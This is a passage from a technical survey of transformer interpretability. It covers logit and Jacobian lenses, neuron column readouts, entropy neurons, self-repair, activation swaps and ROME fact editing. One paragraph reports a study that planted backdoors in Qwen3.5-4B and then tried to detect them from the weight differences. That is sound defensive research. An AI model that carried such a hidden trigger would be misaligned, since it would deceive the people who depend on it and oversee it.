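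The last row of the table shows why researchers read single columns: a layer's summed output is much harder to read than its parts.

### Reading the other matrices

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the method to the rest of the weights, mainly in GPT-2 medium. A neuron's row k in the input matrix W_in doesn't write anything, so it has no direct effect on the logits. But the neuron's activation depends on the dot product of k with the hidden state h, and this can be rewritten as a product of two lists of token scores:

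h · k = (W_U h) · (Pk)

This holds for any matrix P for which W_UᵀP is the identity. The first list is the readout of the hidden state, without normalization, and the second indicates which tokens in that readout would activate the neuron. Dar and colleagues replace P with W_U because an exact P gives lists whose top few tokens represent the whole vector poorly, and reading all 50,257 entries is impractical.

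For an attention head, the same method gives two tables of token pairs. One shows how strongly a position that reads as token A attends to a position that reads as token B. The other shows which tokens the head promotes after attending to a given token. Each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers look only at the largest ones.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on people judging word lists. Dar and colleagues projected the weights of two BERT models that differed only in their random initialization, and found that each layer of one matched the same layer of the other. They also took a model fine-tuned to classify film reviews and used the vocabulary to translate its weights into a model without that training. In 30% of cases, the resulting model classified reviews with 70% accuracy. So the projection preserves something that different models share, but usually not enough to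 transfer a skill. Neither test shows that the top words of a particular row or column describe its function.

Dar and colleagues leave out LayerNorm, arguing that normalization changes only the length of an update and not its direction. Dividing by s does change only the length, but multiplying by the learned weights g can also change the direction, as the column (3, 1, 0) shows.

### When the neuron fires, and with which sign

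Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" in two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The output reading shows what the two contexts have in common, but an automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. However, no one could tell from the output reading alone that the neuron activates on a question about password cracking.

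The same neuron shows why the sign matters. Its gate, the extra factor in a gated MLP, is open only when the activation is negative. The neuron therefore adds −w, and "John" is among the bottom tokens in the column's list, so someone who read only the top tokens would get the wrong words.

How much this matters depends on the architecture. WikiLM's activations are never negative, and GPT-2's never fall below about −0.17, so in both models the words at the top of the list are usually the relevant ones. The coefficients on the columns of an attention output matrix have no such limit. When Katz and Belinkov gave GPT-2 the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", one of the most active of these columns had a negative coefficient. Its word list had little to do with the model's answer because the negative coefficient suppressed those words.

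An editor who wants to restore a lost answer will often find no column that pushes it down. In a 24-layer GPT-2, Geva and colleagues examined the ten strongest columns in a layer whenever a token lost first place. On average, these columns changed that token's score by only 0.1, compared with 1.3 for tokens that had just moved into first place for good. Tokens mostly lost first place because the scores of other tokens rose, although in the last two layers some columns pushed the leading token down strongly.

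### What later layers do with the output

A column in the middle of the network also affects the output through the layers above it. To include their average effect, a researcher can insert the Jacobian lens's matrix J for that layer:

r = W_U (g ⊙ Jw)

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested this kind of correction on changes in weights. The researchers planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, subtracted the original weights from the altered ones, and decoded the directions in which the difference wrote most strongly. They checked how high a word naming the backdoor ranked. The Jacobian lens improved the median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the rank in a list combined over all layers, because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers. The variant that averages the Jacobian within clusters of states did better than the plain projection in all 12 settings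 and placed a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of them.

Each backdoor also had a control model, trained on the same prompts with normal answers. In one case, refusal words had looked like a sign of the backdoor, but the control showed they weren't. A sensible word in a weight readout can therefore reflect the training prompts rather than the behaviour someone is looking for.

Shone and Dunlap tested the effect of depth by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes plain projection seem less risky than the drift Belrose and colleagues measured in hidden states would suggest. But it doesn't make a neuron's direct effect a good measure of its importance, since most neurons in the models Oh and colleagues trained acted through later layers.

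### Neurons that change only the confidence

Some neurons have long write directions but meaningless word lists. Katz and Belinkov noticed a group of these neurons in GPT-2 that were active on every input, and guessed that they added a constant bias. Other researchers later named them entropy neurons, after the measure of how spread out the model's predictions are. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work.

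They looked for last-layer columns that are long but add nearly the same amount to every token's logit. Adding an equal amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so such a column appears to do nothing. But training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which would have shrunk a useless column.

A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix finds perpendicular directions in the residual stream and orders them by how strongly the matrix responds to each. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 such directions, the response drops almost to zero at around the 755th. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the remaining dozen or so. Their output makes the hidden state longer without moving any logit directly. The final normalization then divides the state by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits together and brings the probabilities closer together.

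To see this in the invented model, give its states a fourth coordinate that the unembedding ignores. Suppose the final state is (5, −1, 1, 3). Its root mean square is 3, so the logits are the same as before and Rome gets 64%. A neuron with the column (0, 0, 0, 1) scores zero for every word. If it raises the fourth coordinate from 3 to about 10.8, the root mean square doubles to 6 and every logit halves:

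| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 2 | 64% | 1 | 46% |
| bread | 1 | 24% | 0.5 | 28% |
| the | 0 | 9% | 0 | 17% |
| Paris | −1 | 3% | −0.5 | 10% |

The order of the words stays the same, but the model is much less sure of its answer.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by fixing a neuron's activation at its average and measuring the change in the model's loss, the penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. They repeated this while holding the normalization's divisor constant, which isolates the direct effect on the logits. The two measurements barely differed for 100 random last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small, but differed substantially for six entropy neurons, where the direct effect was sometimes only a small fraction of the total. The results were broadly consistent in larger GPT-2, Pythia,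 Phi-2, Gemma and LLaMA2 models, up to 7 billion parameters.

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It matters most in repeated text, where the next word is easy to predict. When the researchers showed the model 100 tokens twice and held the neuron at its earlier average during the repetition, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. An editor who deleted this neuron because its word list was meaningless would make the model overconfident, and a test that checked only the top answer might not detect the change.

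Confidence can also depend on neurons whose lists do look meaningful. Stolfo and colleagues found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One in Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones, as its list suggests. It also makes the model less confident, because the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur, and the neuron brings its predictions closer to the overall token frequencies.

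Geva and colleagues found columns in the upper layers of both their models that promote rare tokens and are mostly active when the next token is easy to predict. They suggest that these columns pass the prediction along without changing its top tokens.

### The dark subspace

Directions that the unembedding barely responds to can also carry signals between layers. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the 5% of directions with the weakest response in LLaMa2 models and called them dark. In the 13-billion-parameter version, these are 256 of the 5,120 directions.

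The main dark signal that Cancedda found helps attention heads do nothing. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so even a head with no relevant information to copy has to attend to something. Many heads attend to the marker that opens every text, which researchers call an attention sink. In LLaMa2 13B, the signal works as follows:

1. The MLP in layer 3 adds a very long vector to the hidden state of the opening marker. Almost all of this vector lies in the dark subspace.
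2. In the layers that follow, heads that have nothing to copy direct their attention to this state. What they copy from it should interfere as little as possible with the next word.
3. In the last few layers, MLPs and attention heads erase the vector, and the state then encodes an ordinary prediction.

Projecting the layer-3 vector onto the vocabulary would reveal nothing about its function. The vector hardly affects any logit at the position where the MLP writes it, and it matters because of how later layers respond to it at other positions.

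Cancedda tested this by removing parts of the MLP's output. The loss stayed high unless the remaining parts included the dark directions. In a second test, Cancedda swapped the dark parts of hidden states between texts. The swap didn't change the opening marker's state, which is the same in every text, and the dark directions no longer made a special difference. Removing them from the opening marker alone did make a special difference.

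The damage was also visible in generated text. After a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska, the model produced disconnected fragments when Cancedda removed the faintest 10% of directions after layer 3. Removing a random 10% made it repeat the same sentence. When Cancedda removed 10% but spared the dark subspace, the model wrote a coherent passage about grizzly bears. The random control shows that early layers are fragile in general, so the fragments alone wouldn't have established a special role for dark directions.

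Stolfo and colleagues find columns like these by measuring the fraction of a column's length that lies in the faintest directions. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the highest fractions acted most strongly through the normalization. In earlier layers, a high fraction could also mean that later layers use the signal, so it is a reason not to dismiss a column but doesn't show what the column does.

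### Does each neuron have one job?

If a neuron does several unrelated things, a list of its top words may describe only one of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the standard view that single neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore study the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into more interpretable parts. Several works from 2026 question whether this is necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do.

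The boldest claim comes from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

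The estimate depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The analysis missed this connection because it covered only the preceding text. An output reading is well suited to catching such cases.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They found that most neurons have one role that accounts for nearly all of their effect, but some have several unrelated roles. The descriptions were most precise for strong activations, which also produce most of the effect on the model.

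Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds instead of what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is the most relevant result for column readings, and it fits the mathematics. A neuron can respond to many different inputs, but it always adds a multiple of the same vector, so it has only two word lists, one for each sign.

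*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's work, reports how many neurons 23 open models have to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The reply doesn't test the 90% estimate. The two findings are compatible because each neuron could have one job even if every prediction depends on many neurons.

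For someone choosing an edit, this evidence makes a column's word list more credible as a summary of what the neuron adds. But the neuron may affect more than the behaviour to be changed. The "John" neuron, for example, has a single output meaning but contributes to answers about both the Gospel and the password cracker. Editing one column is also usually not enough to change a fact, since Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. When they selected neurons for practical uses in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used each neuron's Jacobian-lens readout, the passages that activated it most, and automated descriptions.

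## Where readouts and causal tests disagree

"Paris" can be the top word in an attention head's readout even though deleting the head hardly changes the model's score for "Paris". Both results can be correct, because the readout measures the head's direct effect, which is what it adds to the logits if no later layer responds to it, while deleting the head measures its total effect, which includes those responses.

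### Direct and total effect

Let h be the hidden state just after a component has written to it, at the token where the model makes its prediction. The final state is h + F(h), where F(h) is everything the later layers add. Suppose a researcher changes the component's output by a small vector δ. For some word, let u be its row of the unembedding matrix with the normalization weights multiplied in, and let s again be the final normalization's divisor. If the later layers don't respond, the word's logit changes by

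direct effect = u · δ / s

If they do respond, it changes by

total effect ≈ u · Jₓδ / s, where Jₓ = I + ∂F/∂h

Jₓ is the derivative of the final state on this prompt. The logit lens replaces it with the identity matrix, and the Jacobian lens with an average over many prompts. The approximation assumes that δ is small and s stays the same. Deleting a whole component is a large change, so finding its total effect requires running the altered model.

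McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, show that these quantities match the definitions of direct and total effect in causal inference. They also point out that only components at the predicting token can affect the prediction directly. A component at an earlier token can affect it only through a later attention head, so its direct effect is zero however much the answer depends on it.

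The invented model shows how far readouts and causal tests can differ. Suppose its state is (5, 0, 1) until a head adds (0, 4, 0). A neuron in the last layer then multiplies the second coordinate by −0.75 and adds the result to that coordinate, a change of (0, −3, 0). The final state is (5, 1, 1), and the model answers Paris. The table fixes s at 3, but letting it vary would change the middle row by less than 0.05.

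| Run | Final state | Paris logit | Rome logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (5, 1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Head deleted, neuron responds | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Head deleted, neuron kept at its old output | (5, −3, 1) | −5 | 2 |

The head's direct effect on Paris is 8, but its total effect is 2, because the neuron cancels three quarters of what the head writes. An editor going by the direct effect would expect halving the head's output to lower Paris from 3 to −1, but Paris would fall only to 2 and tie with Rome. The Jacobian lens would predict this correctly if the neuron responded the same way on most prompts.

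Cancellation on this scale is common in real models. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) split the logit of the predicted token into contributions from single neurons and attention channels in 18 models. The contributions that pushed the token down were a median of seven times the net total, compared with three times (6 to 2) in the invented model. The number of components that seem to matter therefore depends on whether a researcher counts the opposing contributions. Thousands of components account for 90% of a prediction when measured by absolute size, but dozens do when measured by net contribution.

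In a 12-layer model that Oskin trained, eight components could reproduce a prediction with all the others at that token set to zero, while eight random components never could. Direct effects can therefore help identify a small set of components that matter, but the size of one component's direct effect poorly predicts what deleting it will do.

### Later layers that erase earlier outputs

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced one case of cancellation in detail. They studied a head in the first layer of a small four-layer model. To track its output b through the residual stream, they measured how much of it remained in a later state a:

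projection ratio = a · b / |b|²

The ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer. It fell almost to zero in the third layer because six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, together removing about 91% of the output.

Janiak and colleagues checked that these heads were responding to the first one by subtracting the first head's output from the values the others copied. The ratio after the third layer's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the first head's output.

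Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts on which the head's direct effect would mislead. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the head appears to promote "bottom" over "top". This apparent effect was just as large when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, while the same replacement sharply changed the apparent contributions of four other heads. The head was therefore not using the prompt to promote "bottom". It could still have promoted the word by a constant amount whatever the prompt, so the conclusion that it contributed nothing also depends on the evidence of erasure.

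That was one head in a very small model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a broader pattern in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). Over about 100,000 tokens, the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers farther apart did not show this opposition.

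To test for a causal link, they rescaled one layer's output before it reached the next layer. The larger they made this output, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. They also split the next layer's derivative into directions, each with a number λ. When the input grows by 1 along one of these directions, the layer adds λ, leaving 1 + λ. For the directions that were strongest in the previous layer's output, λ clustered around −1, where the layer completely removes the increase, and around 0.5, where it reinforces it.

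A logit lens reading taken between two such layers can therefore include words that the next layer removes. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidates and the next removes the wrong ones, but they didn't test this explanation.

They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Much of the early evidence for word readouts, including nostalgebraist's first tests and most of the work on reading columns, comes from GPT-2, so it may make plain projection look safer than it is in Llama or Qwen. GPT-2 isn't free of erasure, though, since the four-layer model has a very similar design.

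A readout's reliability also depends on distance from the output. In Oskin's model, a vector written before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction by the final state, while one written in the last third kept up to eight tenths. Oskin also tested whether the unembedding could identify links between components in the middle of the network. Scoring the writing component through the unembedding and the receiving component in the terms of its own layer gave a correlation of −0.02. When Oskin scored both in the receiving layer's terms, the correlation rose to 0.28. That is still weak, but it shows that failing to find a link through the unembedding doesn't mean two components are independent.

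### Components that take over

Deletion can also understate a component's effect. McGrath and colleagues ran 1,209 factual prompts through a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, replacing the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. On most prompts and in most layers, this did less damage than the layer's direct effect implied. They had expected at least as much, since the replacement might also disrupt later layers.

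The later layers had compensated in two ways. In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was a middle one, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues call the first response the Hydra effect, and the general term for such compensation is self-repair.

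They use two small formulas to explain why the cause matters. Let a component contribute x and let a later one contribute f, so that the output is x + f:

- With erasure, f = −x. The output is zero whether or not the component is there, so it contributed nothing to begin with.
- With self-repair, f = 0 while the component works, and f supplies the missing x when it doesn't. The component did produce the answer, and its removal only activated a substitute.

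Deleting the component changes nothing in either case, but the direct effect is misleading in the first and the deletion test is misleading in the second.

Early layers showed the opposite mismatch. Removing them did great damage even though their direct effects were close to zero, as expected of components that prepare information for later layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the result to single heads on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the actual change in the right word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the repair was larger than the loss, so removing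 the head raised the right word's logit.

Some of this repair needs no substitute component. Removing a head usually makes the final state shorter, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number, s′ instead of s. The new logit is

new logit = (s / s′) × (old logit − direct effect)

For example, if the old logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and s/s′ is 1.02, the new logit is 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

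Neurons account for another part of the repair. As in the invented model, a neuron that was suppressing the head's contribution stops doing so once the head is removed. A few neurons often produced much of this repair, but which neurons did so varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

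This unevenness is probably a bigger problem for someone editing weights than the average is, because deleting a head could remove a wrong answer on one prompt, leave it in place on another and strengthen it on a third.

### Swapping one word for another

A more selective test changes only the part of a hidden state that corresponds to one word. Let d_old and d_new be unit vectors for two words. In the version that Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, use, the edited state is

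h′ = h − (h · d_old) d_old + k |h · d_old| d_new

The second term removes the old word, and the third adds k times as much of the new word. The rest of the state stays the same.

Gurnee and colleagues ran the largest set of such experiments. They exchanged the amounts of the two words at every token over a range of layers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but it answered 6 when they swapped "spider" for "ant". Across 50 two-step questions, with random replacements from the same category, the new answer ranked first in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

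The swap could have worked just because the "ant" direction already contained some of the "6" direction. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to represent the animal first and then derive the number from it.

They also tested whether the words matter more than the rest of the hidden state. For each intermediate concept, they averaged hidden states from prompts that imply it, then split the average into a combination of up to 25 Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The combination accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance.

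| What they swapped | Trials with the new answer on top |
|---|---|
| The Jacobian-lens directions of the two words | 60% |
| The part that lens directions can express | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

So a small readable part of the state produced most of the effect, and the rest of the state acted mainly by changing that part in later layers. This is the best evidence that a readout can identify directions a model uses. However, it comes from two-step questions, and the swap failed in at least 30% of trials on those.

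The same direction can also serve many purposes. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked 16 different things about them, such as a country's capital, language or continent. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries, which were strongly present in the readouts, and poorly for number words, which weren't. The wide reach of the country directions would help an editor who wanted to change all the model's output about France, but it would cause side effects if the editor wanted to correct only one fact.

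### Words that are readable but unused

Zahedi and colleagues used swaps to compare two places where the same word is readable. They had Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model from Google, complete prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They kept the prompts it completed correctly, 25 about the United States and 30 about other countries.

The Jacobian lens typically ranked the state among its top five words at the city's token from layer 7 onward, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. On the Dallas question, "Texas" also appeared at the last token from layer 23, shortly before "Austin" did. Someone looking only at the readouts would see two possible places to edit.

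The swaps gave very different results at the two tokens:

| Where they swapped the state or country | American questions | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| At the city | 92% | 98% |
| At the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

Swapping "Texas" for "California" at "Dallas" changed the answer to "Sacramento". The same swap at the last token made the model answer "California". Random edits of the same size never worked. At "Dallas", swapping the state worked better than swapping the city's name, which suggests that the later layers were using the state.

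Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy of "Texas" at the city and doesn't use the one at the last token. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain, because a failed swap may only mean that the lens direction isn't the one the model uses at that token. Copying the whole last-token state from a question about Oakland did change the answer at layer 25 and later, but by then that state may already have contained "Sacramento". Either way, the readout didn't give an editor a direction at the last token that could change the answer.

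The readout and the causal test also disagree on the questions about other countries. Swapping the country at the city's token redirected 98% of the answers, so the model could evidently use the country as a step. But in the readout at the last token, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of the questions, which suggests that the model had memorized the capital for each city and skipped the country. The order in which words appear at one token can mislead when the computation happens mostly at another.

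A model may also use a word in the readout for some tasks but not others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages in various languages, each with several tasks. The language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often in every task. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named the wrong language and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. Editing the "Spanish" found in the readout would therefore not stop the model from writing in Spanish.

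### Information that is used but unreadable

In other tasks, the model clearly uses something that the lens doesn't show. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma five examples of a word and its antonym, or an English word and its French translation, followed by a new word. Copying in the whole hidden state from the same prompt with a different new word made Gemma give that word's answer in 80% of antonym cases and 88% of translation cases. Swapping lens directions did so in at most 7% of cases, whichever lens was used.

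The information was in the state, since copying it worked. But in early layers the Jacobian lens ranked the word only about 200th at its own token, while country names ranked first or second from the first layer on. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse. Zahedi and colleagues think this comes from averaging over contexts. A country's name has much the same effect everywhere, but a word like "flat" has a different effect for each sense, and averaging loses most of it.

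It can be too late to edit a word's state by the time the context has settled which sense applies. In these prompts, the information that later tokens use from the word has reached them by layer 21 or 22, so changing the word's state after that has no effect. The Jacobian-lens swap worked for only one of 100 antonym pairs. Replacing "undue" with "rural" produced "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20.

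Line breaks are an even clearer case. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 text wrapped at a fixed width and asked it to continue. The model broke lines at about the right column, which requires some record of length, yet no numbers appeared in the readouts. Swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers instead asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readouts, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model can hold the same quantity in two forms, and editing the readable form doesn't necessarily affect the other.

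### Choosing a direction to write

The two lenses also give different directions for the same word. Under the logit lens, a word's direction is u, its row of the unembedding matrix. The Jacobian lens scores the word by u · (Jh), which equals (Jᵀu) · h, so the word's direction under that lens is Jᵀu. In Gemma's early layers the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.06 at layer 8. They become similar only near the output, where the average cosine reaches 0.79.

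Zahedi and colleagues tested two interventions on prompts such as "Q: France / A:", which Gemma completes with "Paris". In one, they added the direction for another answer at the last token to set the output directly. In the other, they swapped the country at its own token so that the model would compute the capital from the new country.

| Edit | Logit-lens direction | Jacobian-lens direction |
|---|---|---|
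| Add an answer at the last token | works for at least 90% of items from layers 6–8 | works for at least 90% only from layers 22–30 |
| Swap a country before the model names its capital | 2% | 73% |
| Swap a product before the model names its company | 16% | 45% |

The logit-lens direction works at the last token because of its direct effect. If later layers leave most of the added vector in place, the final state still contains much of the word's row of the unembedding matrix, which gives that word a high score. Nothing written at the country's token has a direct effect on the answer, so an edit there has to change what later attention heads and MLPs receive. The Jacobian lens includes such effects because it averages over the current token and all later ones.

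The Jacobian-lens direction's failure at the last token is harder to explain, because by construction it is the direction in which a small change raises the word's average score the most. Zahedi and colleagues argue that the direction represents an input for further reasoning, and little reasoning remains at that point. The test probably contributes too, because the average includes effects on later tokens, which don't exist here, and because the added vector was as long as the hidden state, far larger than the small changes that a derivative describes.

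The swaps at the country's token moved the state by only 1–5% of its length. On a separate set of 20 pairs per task, they worked about 79% as often as copying the whole state in the country task and 62% as often in the product task. These results come from one model with short prompts and single-token words, although a small trial on Gemma-3-1B gave the same split.

A weight edit can't cleanly separate the two purposes, because an edited neuron may be active at the last token of one prompt and in the middle of another.

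### Removing the readable words

Gurnee and colleagues also removed many words at once instead of replacing one. At every token, over a range of layers, they deleted the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions from the hidden state. They kept any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer.

Doing this over the widest range of layers cut accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to almost zero. Scores for translation, summarization and sonnet writing also dropped sharply, to well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. But performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text. Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school maths problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

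The readable directions therefore matter a lot for some tasks and hardly at all for others, and Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict which tasks will need them. The experiment also doesn't correspond to any simple weight edit, because it used a newly chosen set of ten directions at every token.

### Whether multilingual models work through English

Readouts and causal tests also support different sides of a long-running dispute about whether multilingual models work in English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler et al., 2024) used the logit lens on non-English text and found English words in the middle layers, which suggests that the models translate their input into English, work out the answer and translate it back. Dumas and colleagues have argued from activation patching that the middle layers represent concepts in a form not specific to any language.

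Lens readings can't show whether a model represents a concept in English or independently of language, because a lens can only output tokens from the vocabulary. If a model uses one direction for largeness in every language, the lens will return the closest token, which will often be "big" in a model trained mostly on English.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The readouts contained "big" and "bigger", and swapping these for "long" and "longer" made the model answer with the Chinese word for "long". The direction that reads as "big" therefore influenced a Chinese answer. But it would also do so if it stood for largeness in general, so the result is compatible with both views.

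Patching between languages has a similar limit. If a state from a French prompt can supply a concept to a German one, the two languages share a representation, but that representation could be either language-neutral or English. A better test would look for effects specific to English. For example, "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, but French uses different words for the two. If the model works through the English word, French text about money should make river words slightly more active in the middle layers.

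On either view, editing the shared direction because of its English readout is likely to change the model's behaviour in other languages too.

### What can go wrong with patching

Patching and deletion can put the model into states that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that a model's response to such states may be poor evidence of how it normally works. For one head they examined in Pythia-160M, replacing the output with zeros was the worst option because it shrank the final normalization's divisor on every token they measured. Using the head's output on other text instead shrank the divisor on about 91% of tokens.

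One recommended remedy is to avoid replacing outputs with zeros, or to hold the normalization fixed during the test. Another is path patching, which changes only what one component receives from another. Janiak and colleagues used it to remove the first head's output from the input to the heads that erased it. When the replacement outputs come from other text, the result depends on which text the researcher picks. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacement prompts because single prompts gave such noisy results.

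The right way to forecast the effect of zeroing a head's weights is to set the head's output to zero at run time and let the normalization and all later layers respond. The edit makes that output zero on every input, so the edited model will run in the same unusual states that the test creates. A researcher who wants to know what the head does in the original model still has good reason to avoid setting its output to zero.

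Self-repair is less of a problem for finding important components than for predicting the size of an effect. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a test that understates their effects will tend to pick them out. But an editor deciding how strongly to rescale a head also needs to know the size of its effect.

When a readout and a causal test disagree, then, either may be at fault, and a further measurement can often show which:

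| Disagreement | Possible fault in the readout | Possible fault in the causal test | What to measure next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large direct effect, small total effect | Later layers erase the contribution | A substitute takes over after the deletion | Whether, after the deletion, later components suppress the word less or promote it more |
| Readable word, but swapping it fails | The model doesn't use the word at that token | The swap uses the wrong direction | Whether a direction built from the model's own states works better |
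| Unreadable word, but copying the state works | The lens has no good direction for the word | The copied state also carries a finished answer | Whether copying still works at layers before the answer forms |

McGrath and colleagues made the first of these measurements and found both causes in the same model. In earlier layers, most of the compensation came from other attention layers. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLPs that had stopped suppressing the answer.

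## Whether locating a behaviour tells you where to edit

Activation patching can show that a hidden state matters, but an editor has to change weights, and many different weights can change the same answer. In the invented model, the model answers Rome because a neuron in the last layer adds (0, −2, 0). An editor could leave that neuron alone and make an earlier layer, which had nothing to do with the error, add (0, 2, 0). If the neuron's output stayed the same, the final state would be (5, 1, 1) and Paris would get 64%.

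### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues chose where to apply ROME with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that compares a prompt with a damaged copy of itself. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researcher saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, here "Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
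3. In the restored run, the noise is the same, but the researcher puts one saved state back at a single token and layer.

The state's indirect effect is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Restoring a single MLP or attention output has little effect, so the researcher restores these outputs across several neighbouring layers at once.

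On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer-15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs look up facts about a subject at the last token of the subject's name, and that attention heads later copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact.

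### From a traced layer to a weight change

ROME uses tracing to choose a layer and a token, then applies the rank-one formula given earlier to make the subject's activation pattern a₀ produce the new output y₀. It computes a₀ by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts placed before the subject. It finds y₀ by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the edit preserves the model's information about what kind of thing the subject is.

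Meng and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts they wrote for it. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on essentially all the original prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was more likely than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Edits at other layers and tokens generalized less well, and the best layer was the 18th, within the range that tracing had identified. They took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there.

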